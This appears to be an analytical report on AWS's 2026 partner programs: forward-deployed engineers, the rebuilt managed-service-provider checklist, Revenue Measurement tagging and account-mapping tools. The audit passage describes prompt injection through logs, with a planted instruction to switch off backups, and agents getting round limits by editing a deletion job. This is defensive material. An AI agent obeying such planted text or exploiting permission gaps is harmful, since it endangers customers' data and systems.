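But TBR does not think partners can copy the vendors' business model. Vendors can subsidize engineers at a few important customers, while consultancies need to keep their staff busy on paid work and reuse what they build. TBR therefore expects the partner version to look like ordinary consulting with more engineering and faster prototypes. It also warns that partners need to know the limits of their role, especially when a vendor wants to control the customer relationship.

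Forrester, a research and advisory firm, reaches a similar conclusion about scale in *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention*. It says companies such as AWS can supply hundreds of embedded engineers, but only global consultancies can supply thousands across thousands of workplaces. AWS's plan for thousands of employees could weaken that distinction. Forrester also doubts whether consultancies can avoid returning to selling one isolated project after another.

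Forrester sees a risk of lock-in for customers. As a company's data, rules and workflows build up around one vendor's platform, leaving becomes more expensive. AWS's semantic layer belongs to the customer and runs in the customer's account, but that account is on AWS. A partner that works with several clouds could help the customer stay able to switch, although a partner that earns incentives on AWS spending has a reason not to.

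Gartner is more skeptical that customers will manage alone. It predicts that seven in ten companies will have to drop agent projects led by forward deployed engineers because they lack the skills to continue or because costs are too high. Coqueiro advises technology chiefs to ask whether they would have to "pay a premium fee forever". If Gartner is roughly right, many AWS customers will need someone to maintain their agents after the 45 days, and managed service providers could do it.

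Both AWS and its partners may eventually lose work to customers' own staff. Forrester reports that Uber sent 30 of its engineers to work in its finance, legal and human resources departments for two weeks at a time. One result was that a financial report that had taken two days took ten minutes. Forrester expects companies to employ such teams permanently. Few can do so yet, so demand for consultancies will be high for a period of unknown length.

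### How rivals treat consultancies

Between 4 May and 15 July 2026, AWS and three other technology providers committed a total of roughly $9 billion to putting their own engineers inside customers' companies, according to Forrester. AWS committed about a ninth of that. The table gives Forrester's figures, with details on Microsoft's partners from TBR.

| Provider | Commitment | Who supplies the engineers | Place of consultancies |
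|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $4 billion | Deployment Company, which OpenAI controls | Capgemini and McKinsey are among its 19 backers |
| Microsoft | $2.5 billion | Frontier Company, a unit with 6,000 people | Accenture and EY have related partnerships |
| Anthropic | $1.5 billion | Ode with Anthropic, a venture with investment firms | Tata Consultancy Services works with Anthropic separately |
| AWS | $1 billion | A unit within AWS | Partners join AWS's teams or lead their own |

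The sums are not directly comparable. Constantin (2026) points out in *AWS puts $1bn into forward-deployed AI engineers* that Amazon is funding the unit entirely from its own balance sheet. OpenAI's company and Anthropic's venture both have outside backers. AWS's figure also includes money for partners.

OpenAI's arrangement gives a few large consultancies a direct stake in the Deployment Company. If that company takes a project that Capgemini might have won, Capgemini can still benefit as an investor. A regional consultancy has no such protection, although OpenAI runs a separate partner program. *OpenAI’s New AWS Director On ‘Significant’ Codex, ChatGPT And Bedrock Opportunity* (Haranas, 2026) reported in August that the program was open to firms of all sizes and covered work on Bedrock.

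Anthropic's venture comes closest to bypassing consultancies, since its other participants, according to Forrester, are the financial firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. Anthropic has also added a services track to its partner program, Channel Dive reports. Under a June agreement, Tata Consultancy Services will contribute reusable tools to the ecosystem around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starting with insurance claims and lending. AWS's terms look better for partners on ownership, because AWS says a partner permanently owns the harness it builds.

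Microsoft resembles AWS most closely, with a large unit of its own and an extensive network of partners. Accenture had already launched a Microsoft practice for forward deployed engineering in March. A consultancy that works with both companies could therefore work alongside a vendor's engineers on one project and bid against them on another.

Google Cloud, which Forrester leaves out of the $9 billion, gives partners a more central role. Haranas (2026) reported in November, in *Google Cloud's $750M Partner Bet*, that Samrah Khan, who manages Google Cloud's partnerships with consultancies, said a $750 million fund was going "strictly toward partners". The fund pays for free training, engineering help and incentives. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The AI industry's answer to weak returns is consultants* that Accenture and Google Cloud announced plans in September to train up to 1,000 engineers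 to install Google's Gemini Enterprise at customers' sites.

Constellation Research reported that Google's $750 million program includes embedding Google's own engineers, so partners won't do all the work. But Google has told partners how much money the fund contains, while AWS's partners know only that some part of $1 billion is for them.

AWS does court consultancies in other ways. Vasquez said that Caylent, Slalom and Quantiphi, which had worked with the Innovation Center, were already on board with the new unit. AWS also runs Business Outcomes Xcelerator, an invitation-only program for strategy firms such as Bain, McKinsey and BCG. Including these established firms does little for a regional consultancy that wants its first joint project.

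### The joint program with OpenAI

At re:Invent, AWS and OpenAI announced that they would also jointly place engineers in customers' companies. The program was part of a wider agreement, mostly about security. *AWS, OpenAI team up on cyber security* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined AWS chief executive Matt Garman on stage for that part of the keynote. OpenAI (2026) said the expanded partnership was meant to help companies strengthen their defenses and put AI into production.

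The engineers come from AWS, OpenAI and the OpenAI Deployment Company and work inside the customer's AWS environment. In Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026), the companies describe themselves as the first cloud provider and AI lab to staff and deliver such projects jointly. According to 최's South Korean report *AWS·오픈AI, 보안 AI 협력 강화⋯취약점 대응에 최대 2500만달러 지원* (2026), the customer keeps control of its data and systems and can keep running the application in its AWS account after the engineers leave.

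Neither account mentions a role for AWS's consulting partners. The joint teams cover much of what a specialist consultancy would offer the insurer, since AWS's engineers know the cloud and OpenAI's know the model. McKinsey and Capgemini could benefit indirectly as backers of the Deployment Company.

Other partners could still do a lot of work around these projects. The insurer might need its old records cleaned up before the engineers arrive, and if its own staff could not extend the agent to other departments afterward, it would need someone else to do it. Partners can also build agents with OpenAI's models on Bedrock without going through the joint program.

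Partners can also offer independent advice. A team from AWS and OpenAI is unlikely to tell the insurer that a model from Anthropic or Google would do the job better, or that the agent should run on Microsoft's cloud. TBR considers this neutrality an important advantage for services firms. This applies most to consultancies such as Accenture that work with several vendors. A firm that has built its practice around AWS's training, funding and sales leads could advise the insurer on which model to use on Bedrock, but would have much less reason to recommend another cloud.

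## The rebuilt program for managed service providers

AWS is rebuilding its program for managed service providers around AI agents. It wants providers to use agents in their own operations and to manage the agents their customers use. Julia Chen described the changes ten days before re:Invent in ChannelBuzz.ca's *AWS rebuilds its MSP program around AI agents and ties more funding* (2026). In June, she said customers were asking partners to set up their AI and then "to actually run it for them", according to Channel Insider's *AWS Expands Partner Support for Agentic AI Services* (2026).

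### What the designation certifies

In managed services, as AWS defines them, a partner actively manages a customer's AWS accounts, services and workloads and supports the customer around the clock. An AWS speaker gave this definition at the previous year's conference, according to the machine transcript in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*. For the retailer with the stock system, a provider would monitor the system day and night, install security updates, test the backups and control AWS spending.

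Any firm can sell such a service, but the AWS designation means that an outside auditor has examined the firm's technical skills and what AWS calls its business health. Business health matters because the provider controls access to the retailer's systems. If the provider went bankrupt, the retailer might have nobody who knew how those systems worked.

A customer can't easily judge a provider before signing a contract, because much of running systems well is preventing failures that the customer therefore never sees. A checklist lets the auditor ask every applicant for the same evidence. AWS trains the auditing firm each year on the updated requirements. AWS can also use the checklist to steer the market, because providers must adopt any newly required practice to keep the designation.

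AWS has its own operations service, confusingly named AWS Managed Services. *What are AWS Managed Services?* (Palmer, 2026) describes it as narrower than what outside providers typically offer, which can include cost control across services and hands-on engineering.

### Version 8.0 of the checklist

Version 8.0 becomes mandatory on 1 January 2027. Chen told ChannelBuzz.ca that it runs to more than 30 pages and mixes mandatory and recommended items on business, people, governance, platform, security and operations. She advised providers to print it out, mark what they can and can't do today, and bring their questions to AWS.

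Palmer works for DoiT, a cloud cost management company that holds the designation and has published some of the detail. DoiT also sells software that helps other providers prepare for the audit, so it benefits if the audit looks demanding. Palmer counts 24 new items and 27 revised ones compared with version 7.1, and says AWS scheduled a pilot from 21 August 2026. The table combines that account with *DoiT Equips Existing and Aspiring MSPs* (Palmer, 2026). Palmer names the subjects without quoting the items, so the right-hand column gives the usual meaning of each term.

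| Subject | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| AI and data governance | Who approves an agent, what data it may read and who answers for its mistakes |
| Prompt-injection prevention | Stopping an agent from obeying instructions that someone has hidden in the text it reads |
| Zero trust for agents | Checking an agent's identity and permissions at each step, even inside the company's own network |
| Observability | Tracking each agent's actions, its use of tokens (the units of text that AI services bill for) and their cost |
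| AI cost optimization | Finding and cutting waste in the AI bill |
| Business outcomes | Measurable results from AI for each customer |
| Forward deployed engineers | A role that providers must now have |

The requirement for business outcomes may be the biggest change for many providers. VMware's *How to Ace the Amazon Web Services MSP Partner Validation* lists customer reports as only recommended in version 5.0.1. Ryan Pugatch, a DoiT vice president, told customers that the standard used to be professional management of cloud infrastructure and is now "demonstrating AI-driven delivery with customer-level evidence".

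AWS also now expects providers to take up AI earlier in their development. In the 2025 talk, the speaker sorted providers into five stages, from basic resellers to global strategic firms. The program sought firms at the third stage, which had good automation and managed infrastructure for customers in any industry. They could add generative AI as they moved toward the fourth stage. Under version 8.0, providers must address AI in the audit for the designation itself.

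Palmer says the new requirements apply to any existing provider with an audit or renewal in 2027, so a firm whose renewal falls in November has most of that year to prepare.

### How an agent might handle an alert

Suppose a provider runs the retailer's online shop, and at 2 a.m. an alarm goes off because the stock database has almost run out of disk space. If the disk fills up, the shop can't take orders. Traditionally the alarm would wake an engineer, who would log in, look for the cause, add storage and write up the incident in the morning.

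An agent could do most of this. It would read the database's logs and recent changes, and might find that a nightly job for deleting temporary files had failed three times. Adding storage would be quick and safe, though it would raise the bill slightly. Deleting the files would clear the backlog, but a mistake could destroy stock records. The provider might therefore let the agent add up to 100 gigabytes without approval but require an engineer to approve any deletion. The agent would add the storage, check that the alarm had cleared and, in the morning, ask for approval to delete the files. If the alarm was still active after ten minutes, it would wake the engineer on call.

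AWS's DevOps Agent is designed for this kind of investigation, and Channel Insider reports that AWS offers providers a six-month trial of it.

An auditor working through the subjects in the table would probably start with the agent's permissions. AWS advises companies to give agents clearly defined identities with explicit limits on what they may do. The provider could show that its agent has a separate account that can enlarge a disk but can't delete anything. It could then produce the log from CloudTrail, which records actions in a customer's AWS account, and match each action to a rule or an engineer's approval. AWS recommends both this logging and human approval of agents' actions.

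The auditor would also want to know how the agent handles hostile text. A log can contain words that a stranger typed into the shop's search box, such as an instruction to switch off the backups. Caylent warns in *What Amazon Bedrock AgentCore’s New Capabilities Mean for Your Managed Services Strategy* that AgentCore's harness checks who is calling an agent but treats whatever an authenticated caller sends as trusted. The application's owner has to supply the defenses against prompt injection. A provider could plant such an instruction in a test log and show that the agent ignored it.

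Rules can also fail in combination. The agent might have no permission to delete files but be able to edit the nightly job that deletes them. Greenlight, AWS's new service for setting limits on agents, checks for such gaps, according to Millward (2026) in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*. Greenlight is still in preview, and a provider would have to understand the retailer's business well enough to write sensible rules.

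The provider can't show results from a single alert. It would need totals, for instance that the agent handled 300 of the retailer's alerts in a quarter, resolved 210 without waking anyone and applied the wrong fix four times. It would also need the quarterly cost of the agent's tokens. Caylent suggests measures of this kind, including successful fixes and the quality of an agent's recommendations. But the retailer cares more about lost orders than about alerts. To show a business outcome, the provider would need to know how often the shop went down before the agent was introduced, and many providers may not have kept that record.

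### Whether small providers gain most

Chen argued to ChannelBuzz.ca that smaller providers benefit most from agents because they can grow without adding staff. The staffing needed for nights and weekends gives her argument some support. Keeping one engineer on duty for all 168 hours of a week takes more than four people working 40 hours each, which is over half the staff of a firm with eight engineers but about 1 percent of a firm with 400. If an agent resolves most alerts, the small firm can have one engineer on call at home and take on more customers before night calls become too frequent. Someone still has to be reachable because AWS's definition of managed services includes round-the-clock support.

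The AWS speaker in 2025, discussing automation in general, said firms that do not build it early will "continually struggle" with the number of support requests as they gain customers.

However, preparing for the audit also takes a large fixed amount of work, which weighs most on the same small firms. If each of the 51 new or revised items took two working days, a provider would spend 102 days on them. That is about 5 percent of a year's work for a firm of ten people and 0.1 percent for a firm of 500. The two days are an assumption, and Palmer does not say how many of the 51 items are mandatory, but the smaller firm's share would be 50 times the larger firm's whatever the total number of days.

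Providers also have to collect evidence for each customer, which is more work for those with many small accounts. A small provider with 60 customers who each pay $2,000 a month would have to show 60 sets of outcomes, while a large one earning the same total from a single bank would have to show only one. Software can collect much of the data, but someone still has to agree with each customer on what counts as an improvement.

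The required role for forward deployed engineers is also in tension with the idea of growing without hiring. A firm with nobody suitable would have to recruit or train someone in a field where engineers are scarce. The cost could be modest if AWS lets an existing engineer fill the role part-time, but Palmer does not say whether AWS allows this.

Some providers already pay for help with the audit. Assure Prime, a consultancy, sells a package in AWS Marketplace in which it assesses a provider against the checklist, fixes shortcomings, prepares evidence and rehearses the audit. DoiT's software assigns each checklist item to an employee and drafts supporting documents. Large providers are more likely to have their own compliance staff for this work.

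*AWS builds new partner strategy around agentic AI outcomes*, a June article in the trade publication ChannelE2E, raised a similar worry about the time and paperwork that small providers need to prove results. It covered a separate AWS badge, the Business Value Realization Competency, which rewards partners when customers confirm that they have met their targets. Chen replied that asking partners to prove outcomes without giving them resources "would be setting them up to fail". AWS gives holders of that competency $50,000 in marketing funds and uses agents to track their progress. A provider would have to earn that competency as well to get the funds.

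Besides the DevOps Agent, AWS offers providers in the managed services program six-month trials of a security agent and of a custom agent in AWS Transform, a three-month trial of the assistant Amazon Q, and early access to an agent for controlling cloud costs, according to Channel Insider. These trials lower the cost of getting started. A small provider that reorganizes its night shifts around the tools will pay the normal price when the trials end, so it should budget for that price from the start.

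AWS says the investment can pay off. The speaker in 2025 said that general providers earn a gross profit of 25 to 30 percent, while the most advanced earn 55 percent. Citing an analysis by the consultancy BCG, the speaker said that an investment in managed services pays for itself in two to three years. That is a long wait for a small firm, and the requirements could change again in the meantime. AWS released version 5 of the checklist in May 2022, according to Reedy's *AWS Managed Services Provider (MSP) Partner Program Validation Checklist Update*, and has averaged a new major version about every 19 months between then and version 8.0.

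AWS would have to compare small providers with large ones to show that small ones gain most, because large providers can also use agents to grow without hiring. Chen's claim is most believable for a small firm that already holds the designation and has many similar customers, because it can reuse the same agents and much of the same evidence. A five-person firm applying for the first time could easily spend more on the audit than agents save it in the first year. It could use agents without the designation, but it would not get the badge or the funding that comes with it.

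### Higher pay for providers that use agents

Chen also told ChannelBuzz.ca that AWS intends to pay agentic providers more in 2027. AWS makes the same promise on its program page, telling providers that the more they embed agents in their own operations and their customers' systems, "the more you earn". Rewards are supposed to rise as a provider moves from "Foundational" to "Differentiated" to "Strategic". AWS lists no rates there and does not explain how much a provider must use agents to reach each level.

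The current payments are similarly hard to assess from outside. CRN's *8 Huge New AWS Partner Programs, Incentives And AI Tech* reported that AWS would pay partners cash for delivering managed services in 2026. Reed, in *New benefits for AWS Managed Services Partners*, describes three benefits that began on 1 January 2026. A provider could earn the first for managing the retailer's use of the cloud, and the second if the retailer also used certain services AWS wants to promote. CRN's *AWS Boosts MSP Partner Incentives* lists the promoted areas as generative AI, security and modernization. The third benefit is for providers that serve governments. Reed refers partners to a guide inside Partner Central for the amounts and conditions, which the public can't see.

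AWS has a clear reason to pay. A spokesperson told ChannelE2E that customers with a managed service provider spend 3.4 times as much on the cloud and have 58 percent better retention. The program page uses the 3.4 figure for "larger customer engagements" and lists a 29 percent improvement in retention. AWS may have measured different things or different years. Both sets of figures come from AWS. Companies with large cloud systems are also more likely to hire a provider, so the providers probably did not cause the whole difference.

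Without rates, a provider can't work out whether the higher pay would cover the cost of the new checklist. If staff time cost $600 a day, the 102 days of preparation would come to about $61,000. An extra payment of 2 percent on $1 million of customers' AWS spending would bring in $20,000 a year and recover that cost in about three years. With $10 million of spending, it would take less than four months. Chen told Haranas that AWS plans to base more of its incentives on tagged customer spending in 2027, so a higher rate for agentic providers could well be worth most to large providers.

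## Revenue Measurement and how partners will be paid from 2027

AWS uses Revenue Measurement to work out how much customer spending each partner generates. A partner marks the cloud resources it is responsible for, and AWS adds up what customers pay for them each month. The total is the partner's attributed revenue. From 2027, AWS plans to base more of its payments to partners on this figure.

AWS (2026) introduced Revenue Measurement on 30 January as Partner Revenue Measurement, though CRN counted it among the launches of re:Invent 2026. AWS renamed it in November, and many guides for partners still use the old name or its initials, PRM.

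Julia Chen told CRN in April that AWS had mostly judged a partner's influence by the sales opportunities it brought in or worked on. She said the missing step was "tracing it all the way to revenue". With tags, AWS can credit a partner even when an AWS salesperson books the deal. The older approach also favored partners good at closing deals. Wyra, a vendor that has analyzed the system, points out that a partner could close a large contract the customer barely used and still outrank one whose customers' usage had grown for years.

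### From a tag to a monthly figure

A consultancy that has built a retailer's stock system on AWS needs a product code to claim credit for it. The code is a string of letters and digits that identifies one public listing in AWS Marketplace. A free listing is enough, according to Clazar's *AWS PRM Resource Tagging Guide* (2026). AWS also accepts listings for professional services, so a firm with no software of its own can take part.

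The consultancy then tags each resource it is responsible for, such as a database or a virtual server, with a label made up of a key and a value. The key must be exactly `aws-apn-id`, and the value is `pc:` followed by the product code. If the retailer pays $4,000 in a month for a tagged database, AWS adds $4,000 to the consultancy's attributed revenue. The credit continues until someone removes the tag or shuts down the database. AWS's *Troubleshooting Partner Revenue Measurement* warns that tags on free services, such as the one that controls who may log in, add no attributed revenue.

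Tags don't suit every product. In April AWS (2026) added a method based on the user agent string, a piece of text that a program sends with each request to AWS. The partner adds its product code to that text, and AWS finds the code in its activity logs. AWS extended the method to more services in August (*Partner Revenue Measurement expands service coverage for User Agent string capability*, 2026). To earn credit for a resource, the partner's software has to contact it at least once a month. A partner whose forecasting program reads the stock database every night would keep earning credit for that database, but not for an archive the program never opens.

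Another method covers software that customers buy in AWS Marketplace as ready-made machine images or machine learning models. AWS automatically measures the computing these products use. AiSeek's *AWS Revenue Measurement adds identity and SaaS account tagging* (2026) summarizes two more methods from November.

| Method | What the partner does | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Resource Tagging | Tags each resource | One partner per resource |
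| User Agent string | Adds its code to its software's requests | At least one request per resource each month |
| Marketplace Metering | Nothing | Covers only the EC2 and SageMaker AI services |
| Identity Tagging | Tags the user or role its software runs under | Needs no change to the software's code |
| Account Tagging | Tags a whole AWS account | The account must serve a single online software product |

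AWS calculates the figures monthly. Wyra says they arrive 17 days after the month ends, so partners would see December's spending in mid-January. The figures appear in the Attributed Revenue dashboard in Partner Central. Bilovsky, Bornholdt and Xu write in *Unlock revenue insights in the new Attributed Revenue Dashboard* that it breaks down revenue by partner product, AWS service and billing period. The consultancy might learn that its stock system drove $300,000 of database spending in November across all the retailers that use it.

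The partner would not learn how much revenue came from each retailer. Clazar says AWS releases only combined figures, and only when a product has enough customers that a partner can't work out what any one of them spends. This protects the retailer's privacy, but a partner with two or three customers may see no figure. It can still check the dashboard's status table to confirm that AWS is measuring its product.

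Adding the tag takes minutes once the preparation is done, which may explain why partners disagree about how hard the setup is. Dack Busch of Qumulo, a data storage company, called the tag "so easy to implement" in a quote on AWS's blog. *AWS Partner Revenue Measurement* (Sharma, 2026), written for Applify, an AWS partner that sells help with the setup, describes tagging as the last step. Before that, the partner has to move to the new Partner Central, link an account, get its listing approved and switch on Cost Explorer, AWS's tool for analyzing spending.

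Keeping the tags in place takes more work. Sharma describes developers who rebuild a resource from an old template that lacks the tag. The system runs normally and the customer keeps paying, but the partner stops receiving credit without warning.

### Credit for individual deals

Chen told Haranas that the new figures are better because the revenue is "tagged and not estimated". This is true of a product's total, but AWS relies partly on numbers from the partner to divide that total among deals, and many AWS incentives are for particular deals.

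AWS's *Revenue Attribution ID* explains how the division works. The partner creates an identifier that connects a product to offers in AWS Marketplace or to deals the partner has registered in Partner Central. Each month the partner enters the percentage of the product's AWS use that belongs to each deal. If the forecasting company serves all its customers from shared servers that cost $50,000 a month and enters 40 percent for the retailer, AWS assigns $20,000 to the retailer's deal.

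AWS has little choice but to rely on the partner's percentages, because only the forecasting company can tell which customer's work used the servers. But AWS doesn't share deal-level results, so the partner can't check how AWS used its percentages. Wyra (2026) reports that AWS also intends to approve payments automatically once a deal reaches a revenue milestone. A partner that entered 60 percent instead of 40 might then get paid before anyone questioned the number. Wyra advises partners to write down how they calculate the percentages before they enter the first one, which is sensible because that record may be their only defense in a later dispute.

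### When payments will change

According to ChannelBuzz.ca, AWS says it will base funding benefits on attributed revenue from 1 January 2027. Eleven days later, Haranas quoted Chen as saying that programs would start using the measure "one by one" in 2027. A partner without tags could lose its funding on 1 January if the first statement is read strictly, but might have months left if programs switch one at a time.

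The two statements are compatible if a general policy starts on 1 January and each program changes its payment calculation later. Other accounts of AWS's guidance support this reading. Wyra reports that attributed revenue becomes the foundation for recognizing partners "across eligible programmes" on 1 January, and that the migration funding program moves to the new tags during 2027. ChannelBuzz.ca reports that AWS will introduce more consistent funding rules during the year. Partners should ask AWS for the date that applies to each program they depend on.

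Partners had to set up the measurement by 31 July 2026 to keep access to new funding requests, according to Assure Prime's Marketplace listing. Wyra says a partner can meet the minimum with one measured product in an account with real spending. That keeps the partner eligible, but if AWS bases a program's incentives on attributed revenue, revenue from anything the partner hasn't tagged won't count toward them.

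The schedule has already slipped. In April, Chen told CRN that all AWS programs would rely on the system by the end of 2026. Further delays are possible, but waiting is risky because partners earn credit only once the tag is in place. Chen advises partners to start tagging now. Assure Prime offers tagging free to partners for whom AWS agrees to pay.

### Fewer kinds of funding

AWS is also simplifying its partner funding. Chen told ChannelBuzz.ca that small partners had found the framework hard to navigate, and that AWS had reduced its many funding vehicles to about 14 deliverables and outcomes. A deliverable would normally be something the partner produces, such as a report on whether a company is ready to use AI, while an outcome would be a change at the customer, such as an agent in daily use.

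If AWS asks for the same evidence for the same kind of work in every program, a firm of ten people could prepare it once and reuse it. A large consultancy would gain less because it can afford specialists who know each program's rules. How much small firms benefit will depend on the conditions of each of the 14 programs, since a few strict requirements could exclude more of them than many easy ones.

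### Business Value Realization

In June 2026, AWS began paying partners for customers' results through its Business Value Realization program. The program is for consultancies, systems integrators and managed service providers that hold Advanced or Premier status and a qualifying competency (AWS, 2026).

A partner registers in Partner Central and nominates a customer's project. It agrees on targets with the customer and guides the customer's staff through several stages of adopting the system. AI agents in Partner Central write a weekly report on progress and on where users drop off. When the partner completes a stage and the customer confirms that the targets have been met, AWS pays the partner automatically, without a separate claim.

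Chen told ChannelE2E that a missed target "isn't automatically a failure", because the partner may still have time to correct the problem. But a partner whose customer never reaches the target would not be paid for that milestone, even if the partner had done all the work.

Deloitte's project for Tower Insurance was one of the pilots. Haranas (*AWS Summit NYC*, 2026) reports that the two companies chose call handling time as their measure of success. Deloitte worked on how the contact center's staff would adapt while it installed the technology. Tower confirmed directly that handling time fell by 26 percent.

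This is better evidence than a partner's word that a project succeeded, because the companies defined success clearly and the customer confirmed the result. The measure is still narrow, because calls can also get shorter when staff rush callers who then have to ring again. A customer would therefore want to track repeat calls too. The managers who confirm a result may also have chosen the project and want it to look successful.

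The other pilot in Haranas's article is weaker evidence. Compass UOL, a technology consultancy, reported productivity gains of 30 to 50 percent among engineers at Livelo, a Brazilian rewards company. It also reported a value of $2.95 million, but that is a five-year projection.

Ruba Borno said in October that the program had grown from about 12 partners to more than 100 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Giving Partners $50K, Post-Sales Support And Better Access*). Justin Copie, chief executive of the Premier partner Innovative Solutions, told Haranas that AWS was preparing partners to share risk with their customers. A partner might give up part of its fixed fee and take a percentage of the customer's savings instead.

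### An example with one retailer's bill

The figures in this example are invented. The retailer spends $100,000 a month on AWS, and an AWS program pays partners 5 percent of their attributed revenue. The consultancy has tagged the stock system, and the forecasting company has tagged the resources its software uses in the retailer's account. The retailer doesn't allow partners' tags on its online shop.

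| Part of the bill | Monthly spending | Who gets the credit | Monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock system | $50,000 | Consultancy | $2,500 |
| Forecasting software | $20,000 | Forecasting company | $1,000 |
| Online shop | $30,000 | Nobody | $0 |

AWS would pay $3,500, compared with $5,000 if partners had tagged the whole bill. Because missing tags save AWS money, it has little financial reason to look for them.

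Now suppose the consultancy rebuilds part of the stock system from an old template and loses the tags on $15,000 of monthly spending. Its monthly payment falls to $1,750, although the retailer pays AWS as much as before. If nobody notices for three months, the consultancy loses $2,250. The cause might not be obvious from the dashboard, which combines the retailer's spending with that of other customers.

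### Who gains and who loses

Software companies are likely to gain most, because they can build the measurement into a product once and use it for every customer. Trend Micro (2026), a security software company, added the partner tag in May to the template that sets up its service in customers' AWS accounts. A consultancy that builds a different system for each client has to make sure each system is tagged.

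Partners with few contacts inside AWS may also benefit. Wyra notes that they used to have to persuade a partner manager that their contribution was real, but now the tags count regardless of connections. A small firm whose customers are growing fast can support a request for investment with AWS's own figures.

Advisers could lose out because they may have no AWS resources of their own to tag. If a strategy firm persuaded the retailer to move its shop to AWS but left others to build it, the firm could get a product code by listing its professional services. It could then ask the retailer to use that code on the shop's servers, but whoever built or runs the shop would want that place for its own tag. Business Value Realization gives some advisers another way to earn AWS funding, though a small advisory firm below the Advanced tier can't use it. Boston Consulting Group is among the first holders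 of the related competency.

Two partners on the same workload have a similar problem. If the consultancy built the stock database and a managed service provider now runs it, only one of them can tag it. Clazar says the provider may replace the consultancy's tag if the retailer agrees. The consultancy would then lose its credit for the database.

AWS says both partners can use the user agent method, which lets each send its own code with its requests. If they have to use tags, AWS tells them to settle ownership with each other and the customer. AWS does not explain in its troubleshooting guide whether it would split the database's $4,000 between two codes or credit the full amount to both. The user agent method also favors whichever partner still has software running. The consultancy would keep its credit after its engineers left only if it had put its code into the stock system. Partners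 would do well to agree on the tags in the contract, before either has money at stake.

Customers can refuse tags or remove them at any time. AWS argues that tags help customers see what each partner's work costs to run, and that partners never see an individual customer's spending. The retailer might still refuse, perhaps because it has strict rules for labeling its own systems. Refusing has little effect on the retailer, but the partner loses all credit for the resources it would have tagged. The partner could switch to the user agent method, which doesn't label the retailer's resources. The partner should ask first, since a customer that has refused tags may not want the same measurement done another way.

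Paying partners by attributed revenue also rewards them when customers spend more on AWS. Suppose the consultancy finds that the stock system could run on smaller servers and cost 20 percent less. The retailer would save $10,000 a month, or $120,000 a year, and the consultancy would lose $6,000 a year in payments from AWS. It could make up for the loss with the kind of deal Copie describes. A tenth of the first year's savings would be $12,000, twice the annual loss. A firm that earns little from fees and depends on AWS incentives has more reason to leave the large servers running.

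This conflict existed before Revenue Measurement. AWS already pays managed service providers extra when the accounts they manage grow, and it pays resellers extra when their AWS business grows. The new system extends this incentive to partners that influence spending on AWS without reselling its services.

Business Value Realization is the closest thing AWS has to a remedy, because cost savings are among the results a customer can aim for. Copie thinks AWS still benefits, since customers who see value from its technology will "keep buying". But a consultancy that cut the retailer's bill could be paid for reaching the savings target and then earn less every month because its attributed revenue had fallen. The retailer can find out which payment matters more by asking the consultancy how much AWS pays it, and for what.

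## Partner Central tools for finding and reaching customers

Vendors and their partners often look for shared prospects by comparing lists of sales targets, a practice called account mapping. At re:Invent, AWS launched Account Mapping and Planning to replace the spreadsheets partners had used for this. AWS also moved partners' marketing work into Demand Center, a new part of Partner Central.

### How account mapping works

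Suppose the consultancy that built the retailer's stock system wants to sell similar systems to 100 other retail chains. Haranas reports that the consultancy can upload its list as a simple table, send it through an API, or connect its customer relationship management (CRM) software. AWS then matches the list against its own records, which it can do for chains in any country, including chains for which AWS has no joint deal on file.

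For each match, the consultancy can see how likely the chain is to buy through AWS Marketplace, how likely it is to buy a particular kind of product, and which AWS programs it qualifies for. AWS (2026) began offering much the same insights for individual sales leads in June. According to AWS's *ProspectingInsights*, AI generates the insights for leads, and the Marketplace score is High, Medium or Low. *Co-Selling with AWS*, published by the co-selling software vendor WorkSpan, lists past purchases, current needs and likely cloud budget among the factors behind that score.

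Neither score measures whether a chain would hire this consultancy. For example, a chain that buys a lot of security software through AWS Marketplace could score High there but be satisfied with its current stock system.

The program results can help the consultancy decide what to offer. AWS announced the Partner Greenfield Program at re:Invent 2025 for migration, AI and security projects. In sales, "greenfield" usually means a company that buys little or nothing from the vendor yet. Haranas also names the Partner-Led Sales Motion, in which the partner runs the sale instead of an AWS salesperson.

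### What AWS learns from the list

A partner's list of sales targets is commercially sensitive. Julia Chen told Haranas that the tool is "like a clean room", and that if AWS has no matching account, "nobody at AWS will ever know or see the partners' list".

A data clean room normally lets two companies compare records without either seeing the other's full list. WorkSpan's *How to do account mapping with a partner* describes a version in which a shared environment calculates the matches and both sides see only the overlap. Chen's promise about unmatched companies fits that description. However, AWS both runs the environment and is one of the two companies comparing lists, so the partner has to trust AWS's internal controls.

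Chen did not say what AWS employees can see about the companies that do match. These could be most of the list, since AWS probably has some record of most large retailers. If 80 of the 100 chains matched, her promise would protect only the other 20. An AWS salesperson who knew the consultancy was pursuing a chain could offer to help, which is the purpose of joint planning, or could steer the chain to a rival or to AWS's own engineers. There is no evidence that AWS uses the lists this way, but before uploading one, partners should check the terms of use for whether salespeople can see who uploaded a matched account, and whether AWS may keep the list or use it to improve its scores.

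Importing leads works very differently from account mapping. According to AWS's *Importing leads*, each valid row in an imported file creates a lead in AWS's co-selling program, and each row must include a contact's email address. AWS therefore receives a record of every company in the file, including any it didn't already know about.

AWS is more careful with its own leads. Before accepting one, a partner can see the company, its business problem and the contact's job title. AWS's *Working with your leads* says the contact's name and email address appear only after the partner accepts the lead, to protect customers' privacy and prevent "lead farming".

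### Caylent's trial

Ann Carpenter, Caylent's chief marketing officer, gave Haranas the only detailed results from a partner. Caylent uploaded its prospects in batches and had results in under five minutes. AWS returned likely-purchase scores for 72 percent of the leads and program eligibility for 26 percent. Carpenter said a list that detailed used to take two weeks.

On a list of 100 leads, 72 would get a score, and AWS would report program eligibility for 26. Carpenter did not say how much the two groups overlap, so anywhere from 0 to 26 leads could have both. If all 26 also had a score, Caylent would have 46 scored leads with no program to offer them.

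The five minutes cover AWS's processing. Caylent's staff still have to decide whom to call and what to offer, but they can start almost two weeks earlier.

Carpenter may have been describing the lead tool from June. She spoke of "leads" and "batches", the terms AWS uses in its instructions for that tool, and CRN printed her comment under Demand Center, which includes both tools. The match rate for a list of target companies could therefore be different. Partners also can't use her figures to judge how well the "clean room" works, because an imported lead goes into AWS's records anyway.

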